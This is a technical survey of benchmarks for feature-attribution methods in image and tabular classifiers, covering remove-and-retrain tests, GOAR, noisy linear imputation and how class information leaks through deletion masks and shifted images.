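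A network trained and tested in this way classified 76.6% of clean pictures correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of the altered ones, even though the alteration was supposed to make the task harder. Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. Their explanation was that the alteration is simple enough for a network to learn to recognise. When they instead moved each picture towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, which requires no true label, the effect disappeared, and the network scored 77.3% on clean pictures and between 72.0% and 73.4% on altered ones. The effect also disappeared when they replaced the single step with many small ones, presumably because the result is then less predictable.

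In their setting, the gradients came from the network being trained, so the marks changed as it learned. In a retraining evaluation, the first model finishes training before the second starts, so the marks stay fixed, which should make them easier to learn.

True labels can also leak when an evaluator selects pixels instead of shifting the image. Jethani and colleagues proved that the top-ranked part of an input can predict the label better than the whole input does if the ranking was made for the true label. Such a ranking gives low scores to evidence against that label, so that evidence is removed first. In their example, a hospital discharge note contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" could raise the apparent risk of readmission from 55% to 80%.

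They then tested seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes. On all three datasets, many of the methods produced selections that predicted the true label better than the complete input did. The model used to evaluate the selections was trained on randomly masked inputs, so it could not have learned to associate mask shapes with labels. They acknowledge that some of the excess could be estimation error, but the excess was larger than for methods that cannot leak the label on average.

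### Attributions for the predicted label

An evaluator can keep the true label out of the attribution by explaining the class that the first model predicts. Song and colleagues specify remove-and-retrain this way for both training and test images. The attribution, v = g(x), and the altered image, x − t·g(x), are then functions of the image and the trained first model.

The data processing inequality applies to this case. In the plain wording of *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), processing data "can only reduce your predictive power". If C is the class, then

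I(x̃;C) ≤ I(x;C)

The altered image cannot contain more information about the class than the original. Jethani and colleagues prove the corresponding result for selected pixels, but only on average. For an individual image, an explanation of the predicted class can still make that class look more likely than it is.

The inequality sets a ceiling and does not stop the mark from holding accuracy up. In the two-pixel example, let the first model predict the sign of x₁, which is right 97.7% of the time, and let v be that prediction times (1, 0.1). At t = 1, x₁ alone gives only 52.3%. The sign of x₂ agrees with the opposite of the prediction 97.7% of the time. A classifier that uses x₂ alone is therefore right if the prediction and its reading of the mark are both right or both wrong:

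0.977² + 0.023² ≈ 95.6%

The shift removes information from the picture, but the mark preserves what the first model had already extracted. Accuracy stays within about two points of the original, and the evaluator draws the same wrong conclusion as with the true label.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) found an earlier form of this problem in explainers that are themselves trained networks. One network selects some of the input values, and a second predicts the class from the selection. Training can lead the first network to encode its prediction in which values it selects, so that the second need not use the values themselves. A gradient is not trained to encode a prediction, but the first model's prediction determines which gradient the evaluator subtracts, and this is enough to encode the prediction in the image.

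True labels can still leak into the training set when the attribution is computed for the predicted label. The first model learned from those labels, and if it fits its training images perfectly, it predicts the true label for each one, so the attributions for the predicted and true labels are identical. This can't lift test accuracy above the ceiling, because the first model never saw the test labels. But the retrained model learns from images on which the mark always matches the true label, and may rely on the mark more than its accuracy on test images justifies.

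The ceiling also assumes a classifier with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) points out that computation can create information that a limited observer can use, as when someone decrypts a message. Suppose two pixels are each +1 or −1 and the class is their product. A linear classifier gets at most three of the four combinations right. If a stronger model computes the product and the shift writes it into a third pixel, the linear classifier's best accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, even though the mutual information between the image and the class is one bit both before and after the shift.

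This may help explain a result that seems to contradict Kurakin and colleagues. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports that label leaking occurred even when the altered images were made without true labels. The paper's explanation is that training changes the network's gradients until a step meant to increase the error slightly reduces it. This explanation requires the network to help make the altered images it trains on, so it does not carry over directly to a retraining evaluation. A retrained network usually has the same design as the first and should learn most of what the first one learned. Still, it would not be a contradiction if the retrained network's accuracy rose above the original level when the images were altered using predicted labels.

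### An identity for the information in an altered image

Information theory can separate what the picture contributes from what the alteration contributes. Let A be any record of the alteration, such as a mask or the vector v. Together, x̃ and A provide a certain number of bits about the class C, and one can count them in either order:

I(C;A) + I(x̃;C|A) = I(x̃;C) + I(C;A|x̃)

The notation I(x̃;C|A) means the information that x̃ gives about C to someone who already knows A. Rearranging gives

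I(x̃;C) = I(x̃;C|A) + I(C;A) − I(C;A|x̃)

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, introduced this identity to retraining evaluations, with the mask as A. The evaluation measures the left side. They call the first term on the right the feature information, the second the mask information and the third the mitigator, because it offsets the second. If the altered image reveals the mask completely, the mitigator is zero and nothing is subtracted from the mask information.

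The information on the left side, I, also bounds the best classifier's accuracy from below and above. For two equally common classes, the lower bound is (1 + I)/2, with I in bits. In the two-pixel example at t = 0.5, the altered image carries 0.72 bits, so the best accuracy must lie between 86% and 95%. The exact value was 92.1%.

The terms behave differently when A is the attribution vector v. Anyone who knows v and t can restore the original image by computing x̃ + t·v. The first term is therefore equal to I(x;C|v), and the strength of the shift has no effect on it. The second term, I(C;v), does not depend on the strength either. Only the third does:

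I(x̃;C) = I(x;C|v) + I(C;v) − I(C;v|x̃)

Removing pixels destroys their values, so the feature information can fall. A shift can be reversed if v is known, so it reduces the information about the class only through uncertainty about which vector was subtracted. An off-manifold mark removes that uncertainty. If the mark reveals v completely, the third term is zero, and the altered image contains at least as much information about the class as the original, however strong the shift.

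This holds even when v carries no information about the class. Suppose we subtract or add (1, 0.1) according to a coin flip that is independent of the class. At t = 1, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 75% of the time. One that also uses x₂ can usually infer the result of the flip, undo the shift and read the class from the restored x₁. This procedure is right 96.7% of the time. This does not meet the definition of class information leakage, because I(C;v) is zero and all the evidence about the class comes from the image. It still spoils the evaluation, and it fits Park and colleagues' description because x̃ and v share a lot of information.

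With the true label, v determines the class, so the first term is zero, the second is one bit, and the third is the uncertainty about the class that remains after seeing x̃. At t = 1 the sum is 0 + 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 bits.

Rong and colleagues say that class information leaks when the second term exceeds the third. This criterion is too broad for v. At t = 0 the image is unaltered, so nothing can leak, but the terms are again 1 and 0.09 and the criterion is met. The second term exceeds the third whenever x̃ and v share some information about the class, as an original image and a good attribution always do.

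A direct measure is the information about the class that the off-manifold part of the altered image adds to the on-manifold part. In the two-pixel example this is I(x̃₂;C|x̃₁), which is zero at t = 0, about 0.25 bits at t = 0.5 and 0.91 bits at t = 1. Calculating it for photographs would require knowing the manifold, and the same difficulty limits measurements of the tangent space.

### When a leak occurs

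An off-manifold mark leaks the class only if the off-manifold component of v differs enough between classes, relative to the natural variation in the same directions. The retrained model must also be able to learn the mark from the training images and find it again in the test images. A retraining evaluation guarantees this by altering both sets with the same rule. In the two-pixel example at t = 1, the retrained model uses only x₂, so it would be right on only half of unaltered images.

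*Hide&Seek* (2026) proposes that leakage is impossible if the altered images follow exactly the same distribution as the originals, because a model then has no mark by which to tell the two apart. The paper concludes that removed pixels should be replaced with values drawn at random from those that are realistic given the remaining pixels. Such images would have no off-manifold component.

The condition is not sufficient if the choice of pixels depends on the true label. Suppose the image is two fair coin tosses and the class is a third, so the image is independent of the class. For class 1, we keep a coin that shows heads if there is one, and for class 0, a coin that shows tails if there is one. If both coins qualify or neither does, we pick one at random. We then toss the other coin again. Over both classes together, the altered images have exactly the original distribution. But two heads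 now come up three times as often in class 1 as in class 0, and a classifier can be right 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Keeping altered images realistic prevents off-manifold marks, but the class can still affect which realistic image appears and so leak.

High accuracy after retraining can have causes other than a leak, such as the duplicated evidence that Hooker and colleagues mentioned. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that an attribution describes the evidence the first model used, and the data may contain more. They also prove that, under certain conditions, features with negative scores can become more informative about the true class once the positive ones are removed. For example, a wheel might count against "car" because it is stronger evidence for "truck", and so stay in the image when everything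 else that identifies the car is removed. To establish a leak, an experiment therefore has to show that the retrained model uses the mark, for instance by removing the mark and finding that accuracy falls.

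## The experiment that shifts images along attributions and retrains

Park and colleagues subtracted attributions from the images of three datasets and retrained classifiers on the results, with and without a step that moves the altered images back towards the data manifold. Without that step, every attribution method did worse than a random vector. When the step was included, the methods could be told apart, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

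Park and colleagues presented the work in 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and posted it as a preprint in July 2024. They mainly wanted to replace ROAR with a better benchmark, geometric remove-and-retrain (GOAR). They made the comparison relevant to leakage to check one part of GOAR.

### Two objections to deleting pixels

Park and colleagues analyse ROAR on a dataset of two images, one from each class. They assume that a classifier can tell the images apart if even one pixel differs by more than a small amount ε, so accuracy falls only after ROAR has blanked every such pixel.

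Let the difference between the images be dx = (1, 2, ε), where only the first two pixels separate the classes. ROAR scores the attributions (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) the same, although the first points almost exactly along dx and the second points about 37 degrees away from it. The scores match because, after one deletion, the remaining useful pixel still identifies the class. Park and colleagues blame the all-or-none removal of pixels and conclude that a benchmark should remove features gradually.

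Their other objection is that the result depends on the choice of coordinates. We can describe the same two images with different axes, one of which runs along the difference between them. If we ignore the tiny third entry, dx is then (2.24, 0, 0), and ROAR needs one deletion instead of two to make the images identical, even though the images and the classifier haven't changed.

People look at pictures pixel by pixel, however, and may want to know which pixels mattered, so pixels are not arbitrary axes. Park and colleagues accept that deletion is reasonable for ranking individual pixels. They also acknowledge that they have verified the two faults only in this simplest case.

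Their example is also flawed because it gives both images the same attribution. Subtracting the same vector from both leaves their difference at (1, 2, ε), so a shift could not distinguish the good attribution from the bad one either. The example works if the evaluator explains each image for its own class, which makes the two attributions v and −v. After a shift of strength t, the difference is dx − 2t·v. For v = (1, 2, 0), this is (0, 0, ε) at t = ½, and the classes merge. For v = (2, 1, 0), it is (1 − 4t, 2 − 2t, ε). The first entry reaches zero at t = ¼ and the second only at t = 1, so the images remain distinguishable at every strength.

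The benchmark is also less independent of coordinates than its subtitle, "Coordinate-Invariant eXplainable AI Assessment", suggests. Subtracting a given vector has the same effect in any coordinate system, but some attribution methods produce a different vector when the axes change. For the image (1, 0) and the gradient (1, 1), Input × Gradient gives (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and recalculate, the result points halfway between the old axes. Changing the units of an input affects even the plain gradient. If we double all the values of one input, its gradient entry halves, and a shift of the same strength t moves that input a quarter as far in the original units. This matters most for tables of data, where the units are often arbitrary.

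### The procedure and its cumulative count

GOAR has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution vector for every image.
2. Move each image against its attribution by a chosen distance.
3. Project the result back towards the data manifold, by adding a little noise and letting a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, clean it up.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered images, and count every image that has been misclassified at this strength or any smaller one.

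The cumulative count is needed because shifting images too far can make the classes separable again. In the two-pixel example, suppose that projection has removed the mark in x₂, so a classifier can use only x₁. Its best accuracy falls to 50% at t = 1, but a classifier retrained at t = 2 reaches the original 97.7%, as if the attribution had removed nothing. The cumulative count still includes the half of the images misclassified at t = 1, so the score stays at or below 50%.

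This count also has a drawback, because an image misclassified once by chance still counts as an error at every later strength. Suppose that each retrained network misclassifies a random 5% of the images. After ten strengths, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the images have been classified correctly every time. In practice the effect is smaller, because networks tend to fail on the same difficult images. But the score still depends on how many strengths the evaluator tries, and an attribution that makes training more erratic appears to remove more information. The score can even fall below the accuracy of random guessing, since with two classes, two independent rounds of guessing get only a quarter of the images right both times.

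### Results with and without projection

The image experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Park and colleagues used a small network with three convolutional layers for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, for CIFAR-10. They compared six attribution methods: the gradient, Input × Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, and GradientSHAP averages gradients at points between the image and randomly chosen baselines. They used random vectors as a control.

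ROAR and its variant ROAD, which fills the removed pixels less conspicuously, hardly distinguished the six methods, especially on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and placed all of them below the random control. GOAR separated the methods on all three datasets, with the gradient and SmoothGrad causing the largest losses. The same two methods did best on Iris, Raisin and Wine, three small tables of measurements.

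Park and colleagues then repeated the image experiment without the projection step. The differences between the methods became hard to see, and all of them again did worse than the random control, meaning that subtracting an attribution harmed the retrained classifier less than subtracting a random vector. Park and colleagues explain this by class information leakage.

The random control shows that leaving the manifold is not enough to keep accuracy high. A random vector also points almost entirely off the manifold, but accuracy did not stay high after the random shift. The attributions must therefore have some other property that makes the altered images easier to classify. That property could be a class-dependent pattern, but there are at least two other possibilities.

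An attribution may cover less of the image than a random vector of the same length. A random vector of length 5 changes each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image by about 0.18, while an attribution of that length could change 25 pixels by 1 and leave the rest untouched. The image shifted along the attribution may well be easier to classify, even if the choice of pixels is unrelated to the class. An attribution is also more predictable than a random vector, because it depends on the image and the first model. As in the coin-flip example, a classifier might therefore infer the vector and undo the shift without learning anything about the class from the vector itself.

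Cai and colleagues explain poor results in ROAR by the fact that pixels with negative scores stay in the image. This explanation applies less well here, because the attribution shift changes those pixels too.

### What projection does to the control

The improvement with projection may not show that the off-manifold component caused the problem, because projection also changes the control images and probably improves them more than the images shifted along attributions. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise. If the entries of the control vector are independent, subtracting it adds almost exactly that kind of noise, so the projected image should be close to the original. An attribution has more structure, so the model may remove less of it. Projection could therefore put the attributions ahead of the control mainly by repairing the control images, even if the class-dependent marks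 remained.

The cleaning may also remove some of the picture. Park and colleagues set the amount of cleaning by the length of the subtracted vector, plus a fixed amount, so the diffusion model repaints more of the image when the shift is stronger. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from this repainting. One could measure that part by cleaning unshifted images with the same settings and retraining on them, but they report no such run. Their random control does not replace this run, because the diffusion model may repair random noise and attributions to different degrees.

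The differences between the methods under projection are harder to explain by cleaning alone, because all of them go through the same procedure at a given strength. The differences could reflect how much class information each attribution actually removes, how well the diffusion model handles each kind of pattern, or both.

### Saliency maps of the retrained models

Park and colleagues support their explanation with saliency maps, which are images of the retrained models' input gradients. The maps of the model retrained without projection contained grid-like patterns that the original model's maps lacked. With projection, the maps looked similar to the original model's.

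This is better evidence than the accuracy curves provide that retraining on shifted images changes what the network responds to, but it does not establish that the network uses the new pattern to predict the class. The network might instead respond to a grid because it subtracts the grid from the picture, much as the linear model that Hooker and colleagues trained used uninformative values to cancel a disturbance. Both uses could produce a grid in a saliency map, even though cancelling the pattern recovers image content and predicting the class from it replaces that content.

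A more direct test would be to train a classifier on the attribution vectors alone. If it did no better than chance, there would be little class information for the shift to leak. If it did well, one could give it only the off-manifold components and see whether it could still predict the class. Park and colleagues ran neither test, so they infer the leak from the curves and the saliency maps.

### Two tests with known attributions

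Park and colleagues also tested GOAR on data for which they could specify the right attributions. They generated points with 64 values each from two classes, centred on (1, …, 1) and (−1, …, −1). The points scatter around their centres with a variance of 0.3 in every direction. After training a simple network, they found that its input gradient v pointed along the line between the centres, as it should. They then made worse attributions by mixing in a random vector w of length 1:

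v_λ = λ·v + (1 − λ)·w

At λ = 1 the attribution is the gradient, and at λ = 0 it is random. With GOAR, the retrained classifier's performance fell sooner and further when λ was closer to 1. With ROAR and ROAD, the performance curves were the same for every λ.

The shift works here because each centre is 8 units from the midpoint, so moving every point 8 units in the right direction makes the classes coincide. If the direction is off by 45 degrees, the points have to move about 11.3 units before the centres reach the midpoint, and the sideways movement adds noise.

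ROAR's failure in this test is limited evidence against it, because all 64 values are equally informative and no order of deletion is better than any other. A benchmark that uses only the ranking should give the same result at every noise level, as ROAR did. A single remaining value is also enough for 96.6% accuracy, because the class centres are 1.83 standard deviations from the midpoint along each axis. The test shows that an attribution shift can measure differences in direction that a ranking does not contain, but ROAR is not meant to measure those differences.

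The Gaussian data also cannot be used to test for the leak, because they scatter equally in all 64 directions. They have no low-dimensional manifold and no direction in which a faint mark would stand out. GOAR's success on these points is therefore not evidence that projection removes such marks from images.

The other test uses *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for tabular data. The model to be explained is a logistic regression, a linear model whose weights count as the correct attribution. Six measures compare an attribution with these weights. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top-ranked inputs that the two have in common. Park and colleagues calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the performance loss in GOAR, ROAR and Eval-X. Eval-X trains one model on randomly masked inputs instead of retraining for each attribution. A correlation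 of +1 would mean that better attributions always cause proportionally larger losses. The table gives the results for feature agreement.

| Dataset | GOAR | ROAR | Eval-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (personal incomes) | +0.97 ± 0.02 | −0.75 ± 0.09 | −0.48 ± 0.11 |
| HELOC (credit records) | +0.95 ± 0.02 | −0.63 ± 0.13 | −0.52 ± 0.14 |
| Synthetic | +0.66 ± 0.03 | −0.87 ± 0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.04 |

GOAR had the highest correlation in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was agreement on the signs of the top-ranked inputs in Adult, where GOAR's correlation was +0.15 and Eval-X's was +0.75.

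These correlations were computed from only six methods and the random control, and the methods probably form two groups. Agarwal and colleagues found that on HELOC, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all had a feature agreement of 1.00. Input × Gradient had 0.21, SHAP (a method that estimates each input's average contribution across many combinations of inputs) had 0.20, and random scores had 0.15. If the attributions in the GOAR study were similar, any benchmark that ranked the first group above the second would show a high correlation, even if it ordered the methods within each group at random.

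The correct answer in this test is also the gradient by definition. Input × Gradient multiplies each weight by the person's actual value, so an input of zero gets a score of zero however large its weight. It measures something different from the gradient, and the benchmark treats this difference as an error. GOAR rates the gradient highest too, because no other vector of the same length lowers a linear model's score as much. The high correlations therefore confirm that GOAR can identify the weights of a linear model, but they are weaker evidence that it can identify good explanations in general.

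Another retraining test reverses the order of the methods on two of the same image datasets. In GOAR, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Cai and colleagues measured a network's accuracy when they kept the highest-scoring pixels and when they removed them, retraining only the final layer each time, and calculated the area between the two curves. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients scored 72.5, SmoothGrad 39.5 and the gradient 26.0. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 20.0, 5.2 and −1.4. The two tests used different networks and also defined removal differently. Cai and colleagues replaced pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses to define a missing feature, whereas GOAR moves the image along a straight line, which suits the gradient. Each benchmark may favour the attribution whose definition is closest to the way the benchmark alters images.

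### True labels or predicted labels

Park and colleagues do not say whether they computed the attributions for each image's true class or for the class the model predicted. This affects how to interpret the ablation, because only attributions for true labels can add class information that the image did not contain.

Park and colleagues used Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods. According to Captum's *FAQ*, users of a model with several class scores must choose which score to explain, and they can choose a different one for each image. The same call works with true labels, predicted labels or one fixed class, so the use of Captum does not show which of these they chose.

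The Gaussian test makes it unlikely that the attributions were computed for one fixed class. The gradient for a fixed class would have pointed in nearly the same direction for every point, and subtracting the same vector from every point removes no information. The large losses in the test suggest that each point's attribution depended on its own class. This could have been the true or the predicted class, since the two groups of points are so far apart that both would have given almost identical results.

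The signs of the attributions also matter. Captum's gradient function returns absolute values by default. These are fine for showing which pixels are important, but subtracting them reverses the shift wherever the gradient is negative. In the Gaussian test, the gradients for the two classes are opposite, so their absolute values are the same, and subtracting those would again have moved all the points in the same direction. Park and colleagues must therefore have kept the signs in that test, but they do not say whether they did so for the images. If they did not, the ablation tested a different vector from the one the theory describes.

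### Replication and later use

Park and colleagues included the code for the projection step in their paper and promised to release the rest on publication. No public release or independent replication of the ablation has surfaced. An exact replication would be difficult because the details about labels and signs are missing.

GOAR has found little use. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations and sorts the measures into 41 groups. The accompanying online catalogue from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists ten references for retraining measures, but not GOAR. Cai and colleagues discuss GOAR but object that using a generative model to remove features "loses precise control over the manipulation process", which makes the evaluation less transparent. Their objection applies to the ablation,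 where it is unclear how much of the change came from removing the mark and how much from repainting the picture.

Researchers have continued to delete pixels instead. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluates a new attribution method with ROAR on CIFAR-10 and with ROAD on ImageNet. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of whether an attribution is faithful to the model, because it controls for the change in the data. Other work still uses generative models to keep altered images realistic. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to fill in parts of the image, but does not shift the image along the attribution.

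## Why models stay accurate after pixels are removed

Deleting pixels also leaves a pattern, formed by the positions of the blanked pixels. Park and colleagues had to infer the leak from the attribution shift using accuracy curves and saliency maps, but Rong and colleagues measured the leak from pixel deletion directly. Their network identified the class from the pattern alone almost as accurately as from the whole image. Other researchers attribute the high accuracy after deletion to the remaining image content. Both explanations have good evidence, and they overlap more than their proponents suggest.

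### Reading the class from the mask

Suppose the object is on the left of the image in one class and on the right in the other. A good attribution marks the object's pixels as important, so ROAR blanks part of the left side in one class and part of the right side in the other. Even if the whole object is gone, a retrained network can tell the classes apart by which side is blank. Accuracy then doesn't fall, so ROAR gives a perfect attribution the worst possible score.

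In this example from Rong and colleagues, class information leaks only if the network can detect which pixels the evaluator blanked. They call an imputation invertible if both the mask and the remaining pixel values can be recovered from the altered image. Filling the gaps with a value that occurs nowhere else makes the imputation invertible. In their identity, nothing then offsets the class information in the mask.

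They tested both parts of the argument on CIFAR-10 with eight attribution methods. Two were Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The other six combined the attributions of many noisy copies of the image by taking their average, the average of their squares or their variance. A ResNet-18 then learned to predict the class from the masks alone, black-and-white patterns that contain none of the photograph's colour or brightness. With masks from the averaged Integrated Gradients, the ResNet-18 reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images and 10% for guessing.

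A smaller network with three convolutional layers learned to predict which pixels of an altered image had been filled in. It made almost no mistakes when the fill was the mean colour, as in ROAR. The retrained classifier can therefore detect the mask, and the mask alone is enough to classify most of the images. These two results do not show how much the classifier relies on the mask when it also has the remaining pixels.

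The mask can reveal the class through the object's shape rather than through an arbitrary code. If an attribution is high on the object, the mask resembles a silhouette, and a person can recognise a horse from its outline. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, would produce masks with similar information. This still counts as class information leakage, because ROAR has deleted those pixels and the new model can get their shape only from the pattern of deletion.

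Similar leaks may occur in text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) discusses Recursive ROAR, a version of the test that deletes words and recomputes the attributions after each round. According to the paper, this procedure leaks the correct label, which makes the accuracy curve oscillate and probably explains why Recursive ROAR's scores vary more than those of the paper's own method.

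### Making the filled-in pixels harder to find

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues replace each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. They call this noisy linear imputation:

filled value = 1/6 · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

The neighbours' weights add up to 1, and a direct neighbour counts twice as much as a diagonal one, which is two steps away on the pixel grid. The method works because nearby pixels are similar. In CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones.

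If some of the neighbours are missing too, their values are also unknown, and one has to solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. For example, suppose that a dark area with value 0 meets a bright area with value 1, and that two adjacent pixels are missing, a on the dark side and b on the bright side. Before the noise, the equations are

a = b/6 + 1/6

b = a/6 + 2/3

and the solution is a = 2/7 and b = 5/7. The filling turns the sharp edge into a gradual one. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and without it a network could learn to spot pixels that equal the weighted average of their neighbours exactly.

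Ideally, the altered image and the mask would share no information, but this is impossible if both depend on the class. Rong and colleagues therefore aim for the two to be independent among images of the same class and to share almost no information overall. Noisy linear imputation doesn't fully achieve this, but the network used to detect filled-in pixels made many more mistakes with it than when pixels were filled with the mean colour.

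The new filling also changed how the attribution methods ranked. An evaluator can delete the most relevant pixels first, as ROAR does, or the least relevant first. When the least relevant pixels go first, a good attribution should keep accuracy high. A good attribution should do well in both tests. The table shows the rank correlation between different ways of evaluating the eight methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

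| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Leakage explains well why the two deletion orders rank attribution methods differently when removed pixels are replaced with the mean colour. An informative mask keeps accuracy high in both orders, which counts against the attribution when the most relevant pixels are removed first and in its favour when the least relevant are removed first. The averaged Integrated Gradients, whose masks gave the almost 80% accuracy, did worst of the four Integrated Gradients variants in the first order and best in the second. With noisy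 linear imputation, it did best in both.

The remaining pixels are the same under either filling, so this change cannot come from a difference in those pixels. The filled-in values add no information either, since they depend only on the remaining pixels, their positions and random noise. The choice of filling does affect how easily a network can tell original pixels from filled-in ones. But smooth filling may also make the remaining content easier to use, so the leak need not account for the entire change. Rong and colleagues say only that their result might mean that leakage causes a major share of the disagreement. They also doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, because an attribution can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being equally good at finding the most important ones.

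The remove and debias benchmark (ROAD) uses noisy linear imputation and tests the original classifier without retraining, because retraining hardly affected the rankings any more. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

### Explainers that learn to encode their prediction

*Have We Learned to Explain?* examines trained explainers that can learn to leak class information, rather than leaking it as a side effect as a gradient does. In these explainers, one network, the selector, chooses which pixels a second network, the predictor, sees. On MNIST, an explainer called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw all 784 pixels.

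Because no single pixel value distinguishes ten digits, the selector recognises the digit and picks a pixel whose position stands for it. The predictor learns which digit each position stands for. The paper proves that this strategy is the best solution for such a pair of networks if using more pixels carries a penalty, the image determines the class, and there are at least as many pixels as classes. The pair then needs at most one pixel per image.

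To detect such codes, the paper trains a separate predictor, the Eval-X model from the comparison with GOAR, on random masks that keep each pixel with probability ½. Because these masks don't depend on the image, the predictor cannot learn that a position stands for a digit.

| Method on MNIST | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the predictor trained on random masks |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
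| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X, the paper's own method, trains its predictor on random masks from the start, so the selector gains nothing by using a code. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, little better than guessing between the two classes.

Part of the fall for L2X on MNIST might instead occur because the predictor was practically never trained on masks that keep only one pixel. Random masks keep 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14. The paper addresses this concern by comparing the random-mask predictor with separate models trained for each subset of the inputs, and reports similar results.

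A selection can also encode the value of an input that it leaves out. In the paper's artificial datasets, the sign of an eleventh input determines which of the other ten affect the class. An explainer can omit the eleventh input because the inputs it selects from the other ten already reveal the sign. L2X selected the eleventh input for 24% to 62% of the data points, depending on the dataset, and REAL-X selected it for all of them.

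These explainers show how much information a mask can encode when training rewards it. Ordinary attributions may encode less, and the experiment on CIFAR-10 masks is better evidence of how much they encode.

### Evidence with a negative score

Cai and colleagues attribute the retained accuracy to pixels with negative scores, which ROAR removes last. They call this the sign issue. Such pixels are often evidence for another class, but they can still help to identify the true one. In their MNIST examples, the negatively scored pixels of a 7 form a 1, and those of a 9 form a 4. A retrained network can learn to classify the remaining 1 shape as a 7 and the remaining 4 shape as a 9.

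The wheel example, with numbers added, illustrates their proof that deleting such evidence can make it more informative. Suppose a large wheel is visible in 60 of 100 pictures of cars and 80 of 100 pictures of trucks. The best guess from the wheel alone is "truck" if it is visible and "car" otherwise, which is right for 120 of the 200 pictures, or 60%. ROAR deletes the wheel from the trucks but leaves it in the cars, where its score is negative. A visible wheel now always means a car, and the best guess without one is "truck". These guesses are right for all 60 cars with a visible wheel and all 100 trucks, or 80% of the pictures. The information the wheel gives about the class rises from 0.03 to 0.40 bits.

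The wheel is more informative only because the deletion treats the two classes differently. So part of what Cai and colleagues call leftover information is class information leakage in the sense used here. Filling in the deleted pixels better would not prevent this leakage, because a visible wheel would still indicate a car.

The proof implicitly assumes that the evaluator explains every image for its true class. Cai and colleagues also assume that the shared feature is more common than the class itself, and they use an approximation in the last step.

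A pixel that supports the true class can still get a negative attribution if the method explains the probability after softmax instead of the raw class score. Suppose a model has two classes with equal scores, so each has a probability of 50%. If a pixel then adds 0.5 to the true class's score and 2 to the other's, the probability of the true class falls to 18%. The pixel therefore gets a negative attribution, even though it raised the true class's score.

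### Keeping the top-ranked pixels instead

Cai and colleagues propose reversing the test as one remedy. In keep-and-retrain, the evaluator deletes the lowest-ranked pixels first, and higher accuracy after retraining means a better attribution. An attribution can then score well by ranking useful pixels highly, even if it misses other useful evidence in the image. The table gives their reported accuracies after deleting 90% of each image and retraining. ROAR keeps the lowest-ranked tenth, and keep-and-retrain keeps the highest-ranked tenth. STL-10, like CIFAR-10, contains colour photographs in ten classes, but at a higher resolution.

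| Pixels kept | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, lowest tenth | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, highest tenth | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, lowest tenth | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, highest tenth | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10, lowest tenth | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
| STL-10, highest tenth | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |

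Under ROAR, all three attributions did worse than random deletion, as Hooker and colleagues had found for the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Under keep-and-retrain, all three did better than random, and Integrated Gradients did best on every dataset. Cai and colleagues consider this ranking correct because Integrated Gradients has the strongest theoretical basis. That argument is partly circular, since an evaluation should test whether the theory leads to better explanations.

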